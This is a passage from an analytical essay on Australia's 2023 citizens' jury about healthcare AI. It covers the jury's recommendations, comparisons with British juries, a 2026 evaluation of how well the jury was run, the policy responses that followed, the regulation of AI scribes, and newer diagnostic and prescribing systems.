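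Mandatory monitoring would cover bad outcomes, performance, misuse and any benefits to patients, clinicians and the health system. This would help fill a gap in the existing evidence, since people don't report every harm to regulators. A regulator can require a manufacturer to report a faulty device, but the hospital is more likely to notice misuse by a busy ward. In Carter and colleagues' summary, the jury proposed that hospitals and other providers should audit systems for performance and bias in their local populations before buying them, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

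The recommendations on training and professional guidance also concern what happens after approval. The jurors' background notes give the example of stroke software that can find blockages in large blood vessels but not small ones. A doctor who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude from a negative result that the patient has no blockage.

On research, the jurors wanted independent experts to check developers' claims, using data from a representative sample of Australians. They would accept overseas data when there was a good reason. They also said training data "must strive to be" representative of the country's diversity. One juror objected to making mixed datasets mandatory, because a specialised dataset might work better for people from a minority group. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a disagreement about how to achieve fairness, which all the jurors wanted. That seems right,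 and the objection is a good one, because a system trained on data from everyone can still perform poorly for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

### Open source software

The recommendation on open source software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change, is the most cautiously worded of the 15. Jurors asked decision-makers only to "encourage and consider" such software. The idea was largely the jurors' own. The booklet had mentioned that IDx-DR's code was patented and not public, and one juror then asked whether all diagnostic and screening AI could be open source with a public licence.

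Their reasons were that the public should own the technology, that governments should avoid creating monopolies, and that health care shouldn't depend on companies' financial motives. They also expected collaboration to lower costs and reduce bias.

Open code would help with some of this, since outsiders could look for faults and a hospital could switch suppliers more easily. But it would do less for transparency than the jurors hoped. The booklet described deep learning models, the type behind Sybil, as too complex for humans to interpret, and publishing such a model doesn't make it simpler. The jurors also didn't say who would be legally responsible for the accuracy of publicly owned software. The company behind IDx-DR accepts that responsibility for its own product.

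### How the researchers read the result

Carter and colleagues conclude that the jury was "not prohibitionist". The jurors understood that AI could cause harm, but they claimed access to it as a right and set conditions for its legitimate use. The most frequent concerns were fairness and the combined category of evaluation, integrity and transparency.

Evaluations of healthcare AI have often measured overall accuracy and ignored bias, and the researchers suggest that a well-informed public might reject this as unjustifiable. They are right to be cautious, because they had asked the jurors directly what to do about bias, and one of the four experts had spoken about harms, so it isn't surprising that fairness features so heavily. But nobody had asked the jurors about open source software, an independent board or school lessons, so they clearly did more than repeat what they had heard.

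The jurors' question and nearly all their evidence were about detecting and diagnosing disease, but many of their recommendations apply to healthcare AI in general. Carter, as lead facilitator, chose to support this broader scope. It makes the results useful to more people, but the jury's views on other uses, such as AI that writes clinical notes, are based on much less information than its views on screening.

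In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial published alongside the paper, Sullivan and Pointon (2024) found it "perhaps surprising" that such a diverse group welcomed AI. They took the result to mean that doing nothing is not an option and that Australia should accept AI with caveats about governance and privacy. They also called for explicit consent before anyone collects or shares a patient's data. The jury didn't recommend this. Its recommendation on data is about representativeness, and it mentions privacy only as one of its reasons for open source software.

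### Earlier juries in Britain

Earlier British juries were asked different questions, which helps to explain their answers. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries of 18 people that met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. The jurors chose between three systems, of which the most accurate gave no explanation of its decisions and the least accurate gave a full one. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients. Only nine chose it for recruitment, and eight for criminal justice.

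The witnesses may have influenced this result. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from job applicants or defendants. Even so, the result fits the Australian one fairly well. The Australian jurors wanted to know about a system's training data, limits and performance, and did not make an explanation of each decision a condition of approval. The British design shows what people will sacrifice, however, whereas the Australian jurors could ask for the rules they wanted without giving anything up.

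The jury in the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019) considered a question much closer to the Australian one. The RSA, a British charity that works on social change, asked up to 29 people from England and Wales under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. The AI company DeepMind paid for the jury, which met on four days in 2018. Jurors broadly supported the use of such systems in the National Health Service, which they trusted, but worried that insurers might obtain the data. Their conditions included unbiased training data, independent audits, and a right to appeal.

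The closest match to the charter comes from the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, set up in 2020. Its 50 members discussed technologies that identify people from their faces, voices or fingerprints. Peppin (2021) reports in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* that after 60 hours of workshops they called for stronger laws, minimum standards and an independent body with real authority. Groups in two countries, considering different technologies, both asked for independent oversight, which is some evidence that the Australian result didn't just reflect who happened to take part. The evidence would be stronger with more varied organisers, since the institute had already called for a halt to facial recognition in 2019.

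### Carter's case to wider audiences

Carter presented the recommendations at the AI.Care conference in Melbourne in 2023, before the paper came out. Pulse+IT reported that she called the jury's question "very open" and emphasised accountability, which she said "really ran through the recommendations". She said the demand for realistic trials was a way to "guard against hype" about how well systems perform. She also said that AI should not make the whole health system perform worse, which can't be checked by testing the accuracy of a single product.

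Carter, Frost, Magrabi and Aquino published their article for general readers on 30 November 2023 in The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research, and the University of Wollongong republished it. They wrote that people want to know whether AI works, but also who is responsible when it goes wrong, and whether it will make care less fair, dehumanise it or cause health workers to lose skills. They presented the jury as a sign of progress in giving communities a say.

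The article ends with the question of whether consumers and communities agree that a use of AI is justified. This is a better question than whether people like AI, because answering it requires a judgement about reasons. The jurors said what would justify healthcare AI in general, but didn't vote on whether Australia should use Sybil or Canary. A health service that wants to introduce a particular system would still have to ask consumers and communities whether its use is justified.

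The four authors also went further than the jury by writing that engagement with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities must be central and must uphold those communities' right to govern data about themselves. The jury had named these communities in its charter but hadn't mentioned that right. One juror reported Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander ancestry, which is close to the population share. But one person can't speak for hundreds of distinct communities, so a national jury can't replace direct engagement with them.

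In a 2024 interview with the University of Wollongong, Carter said the team hadn't known what the jury would recommend. She hoped clinicians and decision-makers would listen to the jurors while healthcare AI in Australia was still "very much in its infancy".

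## How the jury was judged and what policy has done, 2024 to 2026

Clinicians and decision-makers had more reason to listen to the jurors if the jury was run well. Carter's team assessed how well it had run the jury, using a checklist it named the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI). Frost and colleagues published the results in April 2026, three years after the jury met.

C-JuRI builds on 2021 guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The guidelines describe the features of a good deliberative process, such as an unbiased question and neutral facilitators, but offer little practical help in checking whether a real process had them. Frost and colleagues turned the guidelines into 14 criteria and 77 items. For some items, jurors rate the process in a questionnaire. For others, evaluators read the transcripts, for example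 to see whether jurors gave reasons for their views, or search the organisers' documents for evidence such as an instruction to facilitators to stay neutral.

Jurors completed questionnaires before the online part and at the start and end of the weekend in Sydney. Frost sorted their answers, the planning documents and more than 30 hours of recorded discussion under the relevant items. Four evaluators then met for three one-hour sessions between March and May 2025 to decide whether evidence supported each item. They had a little over two minutes per item, although they had received the evidence beforehand.

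### What the evaluation found

The jury met 67 of the 77 items, and the evaluators saw room for improvement on 11 of those. It failed three. One item, about algorithms, didn't apply, and the other six were questions for jurors that the team only thought of after the jury was over.

All three failures were about disclosure. The team didn't publish the names of its expert reference group, which had influenced the design. It didn't tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, and the people who chose it didn't publicly declare any conflicts of interest. Frost and colleagues call the missing names an oversight, and say that openness about the evidence might have given jurors more chance to shape it. These failures are easy to fix next time, but they mattered in 2023 because jurors who don't know who picked the speakers can't easily ask who was left out.

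The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable or very knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, but people would probably also feel more knowledgeable after two weeks of one-sided material. The transcripts are better evidence because they show jurors citing what they had heard and weighing trade-offs. However, the evaluators worked from one or two of the best quotations for each item, which can show that something happened but not how often. Frost and colleagues admit that they couldn't tell whether all jurors engaged with the evidence equally.

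The total of 67 is also generous, because an item could pass when a sizeable minority of jurors disagreed. Nearly a third felt they didn't have enough time, and eight didn't find the message boards an easy way to talk to each other. Three disagreed that everyone had an equal opportunity to speak, and six commented that some people spoke more than others. In future, Frost and colleagues want co-facilitators to watch for people who aren't getting a say. They have also changed the questionnaire to ask only whether all jurors had opportunities to speak, reasoning that people won't always speak for the same amount of time. The new wording is realistic, but it makes the item easier to pass.

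They suggest a narrower question as one way to ease the time pressure. Carter and Aquino (2025), in *The National Australian Citizens' Jury on using genomics in newborn bloodspot screening*, describe a later jury with a narrower question. Its 30 adults considered when, if ever, Australia should use genomics in the programme that tests newborn babies' blood for rare conditions. These jurors were advising on one existing programme, whereas the 2023 jurors had to consider every kind of diagnostic AI.

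The most serious shortcoming for policy was that few policymakers took part. The reference group included one policy expert. Frost and colleagues say it would have been better to involve the officials in charge of the relevant policies and get them to commit to a response.

### Overlapping roles and self-selection

Carter was the jury's lead facilitator and one of its four evaluators. Two other evaluators, Frost and Aquino, had helped plan and moderate it. The team invited the fourth, Annette Braunack-Mayer, to provide "an independent view", but she works at Carter's centre too. The four expert speakers had become co-authors of the paper that reported the jury's recommendations, so nearly everyone who informed, guided or assessed the jurors had some stake in the jury's success.

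None of this shows that anyone steered the jurors, who came up with several ideas of their own. All but one felt that the facilitator listened to them. But the evaluation is weakest on undue influence, where the overlapping roles matter most, because four of the six questions that the team thought of too late were about it: whether the jury's question was biased, whether observers interfered, whether facilitators pushed jurors towards certain conclusions, and whether the evidence covered everything important.

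Frost and colleagues acknowledge that C-JuRI relies on the evaluator's judgement. They recommend that future juries, where resources allow, have an independent evaluator who watches the deliberation as it happens. They also published the completed checklist, so outsiders can challenge individual ratings. Both are good responses, but an independent evaluator can no longer watch the 2023 jury deliberate.

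Self-selection is harder to fix. Sullivan and Pointon point out that a jury will favour people willing to give up their time and exclude those who don't feel comfortable taking part. Matching the jurors to the population on age or education doesn't correct this. A 60-year-old builder who volunteers for 18 days of discussion about AI may well be more curious or trusting than other builders of that age.

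Some deliberative democrats would survey the volunteers first and choose jurors with a wide range of opinions. Frost and colleagues reply that critics of this approach say it treats opinions as fixed before the discussion that is supposed to form them. They don't think any alternative is clearly better than matching on demographic traits. The first questionnaire asked jurors about their initial support for AI, so comparing their answers with the general population's views would be an easy partial check.

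### The objection from justice

Another objection is that tying legitimacy to deliberation can sacrifice too much justice. Daniels and Sabin, whose conditions for a just decision Carter adopted in 2014, are among those who hold, roughly, that a policy is legitimate only if it comes from democratic deliberation, with reasons that everyone with a stake can see. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans, seems legitimate even though it didn't come about that way. If reformers had needed a fully public process to pass it legitimately, many people might have gone without care.

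The same could happen with AI. Suppose a state could either start using software next month to check the eyes of people with diabetes in remote towns, or spend a year on a jury first. Some people might lose their sight during that year. Carter's argument still holds if its conclusion is only that good deliberation gives people more reason to accept a decision, which is all its steps support. But the example does mean that a health service can sometimes be right to go ahead without a jury.

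### What happened to the recommendations

The University of Wollongong says that the jury's recommendations informed a national policy roadmap and that the team shared them with government agencies, professional bodies and consumer groups. The roadmap is the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare's *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023). Some of its 16 recommendations closely resemble the jury's, including calls for evidence that systems work in real settings, openness about which populations the training data came from, better monitoring after sale and a public education programme. But the roadmap also drew on a survey of 180 organisations and a workshop with more than 30 peak bodies, which represent professions, industries or consumers. Many experts already held such views, so it is hard to say what the jury added.

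The roadmap departed from the jury's main proposal by recommending a government-led National AI in Healthcare Council to coordinate the agencies that already had legal responsibilities. Consumers and industry would both have seats, whereas the jurors had wanted a chair independent of both the health system and investors. The Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, which supported the roadmap, held in 2023 that healthcare AI needs no separate regulator. That view is compatible with the jury's proposal if the new body only manages a charter. A second regulator could duplicate the TGA's work, but more than half of the jury's recommendations are outside a device regulator's powers, and somebody would still have to carry them out.

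The federal government had a chance to respond when it reviewed its health laws. The Australian Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) followed a public consultation that drew 69 formal written responses, including a joint one from Carter's centre and a health innovation institute at Macquarie University. More than 70% of those who answered the relevant question wanted an Australian body dedicated to overseeing healthcare AI, but none of the review's seven findings proposes one. The department acknowledged a need for national policy leadership, but concluded that its own laws would be largely adequate for AI after minor amendments. It suggested that mandatory economy-wide rules, then still a proposal, could help fill the gaps.

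The review lists the jury paper and two of the team's papers on breast screening among its references but never discusses the jury. The jury may have had some indirect influence, because the department also considered the roadmap. The omission is still odd, because the government had the jury's results and the review says many people don't understand AI or rely on the media for their views, which makes it hard for them to discuss its risks and benefits in any depth. Citizens' juries are designed to solve that problem.

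*Don't Walk. Run* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026), the third edition of the roadmap, reports that Australia still had no coordinated national approach to healthcare AI in July 2026. Its list of progress since 2023 includes no national charter or independent body to manage one, but it does include work on some of the jury's other recommendations.

| What the jury wanted | Position in July 2026, according to Coiera and colleagues |
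|---|---|
| A national charter | A voluntary governance code from two industry associations, but no charter |
| An independent body | Separate advisory groups at several government agencies |
| Clear directions from professional bodies | Guidance from the national regulator of health professionals and from bodies for GPs, radiologists, physiotherapists and nurses |
| Mandatory monitoring | Monitoring after sale still needs "immediate prioritisation and resourcing" |
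| Community education | A national campaign is still only a recommendation |

The clearest progress is in professional guidance, though professional bodies had their own reasons to write it. Magrabi was one of the jury's four expert speakers and is a co-author of the new roadmap, but the roadmap recommends that an expert group advise the government, with places for consumers, and that it act faster than government advisory groups usually do. A consumer representative on a committee of professionals is a poor substitute for 30 people with time to learn and argue. Sullivan and Pointon asked in 2024 for continuing, systematic public input, and a permanent citizens' panel could provide it without starting from nothing each time.

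iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* reports that the government plans to create an office to coordinate regulation. A government office would not have the independence the jurors wanted.

### AI scribes

AI scribes, which record consultations and draft the clinical notes, were outside the jury's question. They have since become one of the most common kinds of healthcare AI in Australia, and they are a good test of whether the jury's recommendations apply more widely. Carter had already written about them in a 2024 article with Magrabi and Aquino.

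The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners estimated in November 2025 that 40% of GPs used scribes. The figure may come from a readers' poll, because *‘Little oversight’* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that 40% of readers of the college's news site said they used scribes regularly that month. Scribes have also spread into public services. Healthdirect, which provides the 1800MEDICARE phone service, disclosed in July 2026 that scribes record its GP consultations, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Healthdirect Australia* (2026). In November, Canberra's public health service chose a scribe for its emergency departments, clinics and primary care, according to *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* (MacAndrew, 2026).

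In a briefing for Senate hearings in February 2026, the Australian Department of Health (2026) warned that AI scribes "have little oversight" and that some suppliers might not know their systems send data overseas. In April, officials told the government's AI advisory group that there was little large-scale, peer-reviewed evidence of benefit and that doctors varied widely in how they obtained consent. They had also found suppliers telling doctors that a scribe could raise revenue by 30% without extra hours or patients. Much of that money would presumably come from Medicare, the public insurance scheme, so taxpayers have an interest in scribes even if every patient is happy with them.

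Under the TGA's rules, an AI scribe that only writes notes, summaries or letters isn't a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses or treatments probably is. In 2025, the regulator found that some scribes were doing this and were "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act", as The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* reports. The TGA then reviewed the 12 most widely used products. Eight were probably medical devices, two needed more investigation and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, a TGA official blamed "scope creep" and said the regulator was moving to compliance action.

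In 2023, Carter and her co-authors asked people to consider whether a use of AI was justified before clinicians bought it. Perhaps two in five GPs were already using AI scribes while the regulator was still working out which products it should have checked. The case also supports the jury's call for monitoring after approval, since software updates can turn a harmless note-taker into a diagnostic aid.

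Sean Stevens, who chairs the GP college's digital health group, told Attwooll that scribes should count as medical devices only if they help diagnose or recommend treatment. That limit is sensible for device law, but it excludes simpler products. Canberra's scribe, for example, doesn't diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, so it is probably not a device under the TGA's guidance. Canberra's health service still has to decide what happens to a patient who doesn't want a recording. Its scribe is meant to run only with the patient's consent, but consent means little if the alternative is to find another doctor. Information Age reported in 2025 that a woman who refused her doctor's AI was told to go elsewhere. The jury's recommendation that patients be able to refuse AI fits this case well.

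### How long a 2023 judgement lasts

Healthcare AI can now do much more than the systems the jurors discussed. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

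Some systems have also started to make decisions that doctors used to make. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Utah already let another company's software renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. In Australia, the scribe company Heidi is planning AI agents for GPs, according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026).

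Some of the jury's recommendations are still relevant. The jurors wanted research that reflects real clinical practice, and a study of simulated cases doesn't meet that condition, even if the scores are high. The Utah scheme would need the kind of continuing evaluation they recommended. They also wanted their charter to be adaptable.

Their requirement that AI perform at least as well as current care may soon become much less useful. If software easily beats doctors at diagnosis, nearly every serious product will pass. Once hospitals use AI routinely, "current care" will include AI, so the test will no longer compare a system with an unaided doctor.

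Exercising the right to refuse AI may also become riskier. In 2023, a patient who insisted on a human doctor could reasonably expect a diagnosis about as good as the software's. If the gap in Microsoft's study appeared in ordinary clinics, the same patient would accept a much higher risk of misdiagnosis, and a health service would have to decide how strongly to warn them. The jurors might still defend the right, since people may refuse effective treatment for many reasons, but they never had to weigh it against such a large difference in accuracy.

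Public views on AI that acts alone are even less certain. Members of the 2022 dialogue groups didn't want AI to make decisions about a person's health. Some may have doubted its accuracy, and better results could change their minds. Others may think a person should be answerable for such decisions however good the software is. A new jury could separate these reasons by hearing the 2026 evidence and then considering a specific proposal, such as allowing a scheme like Utah's in Australia.
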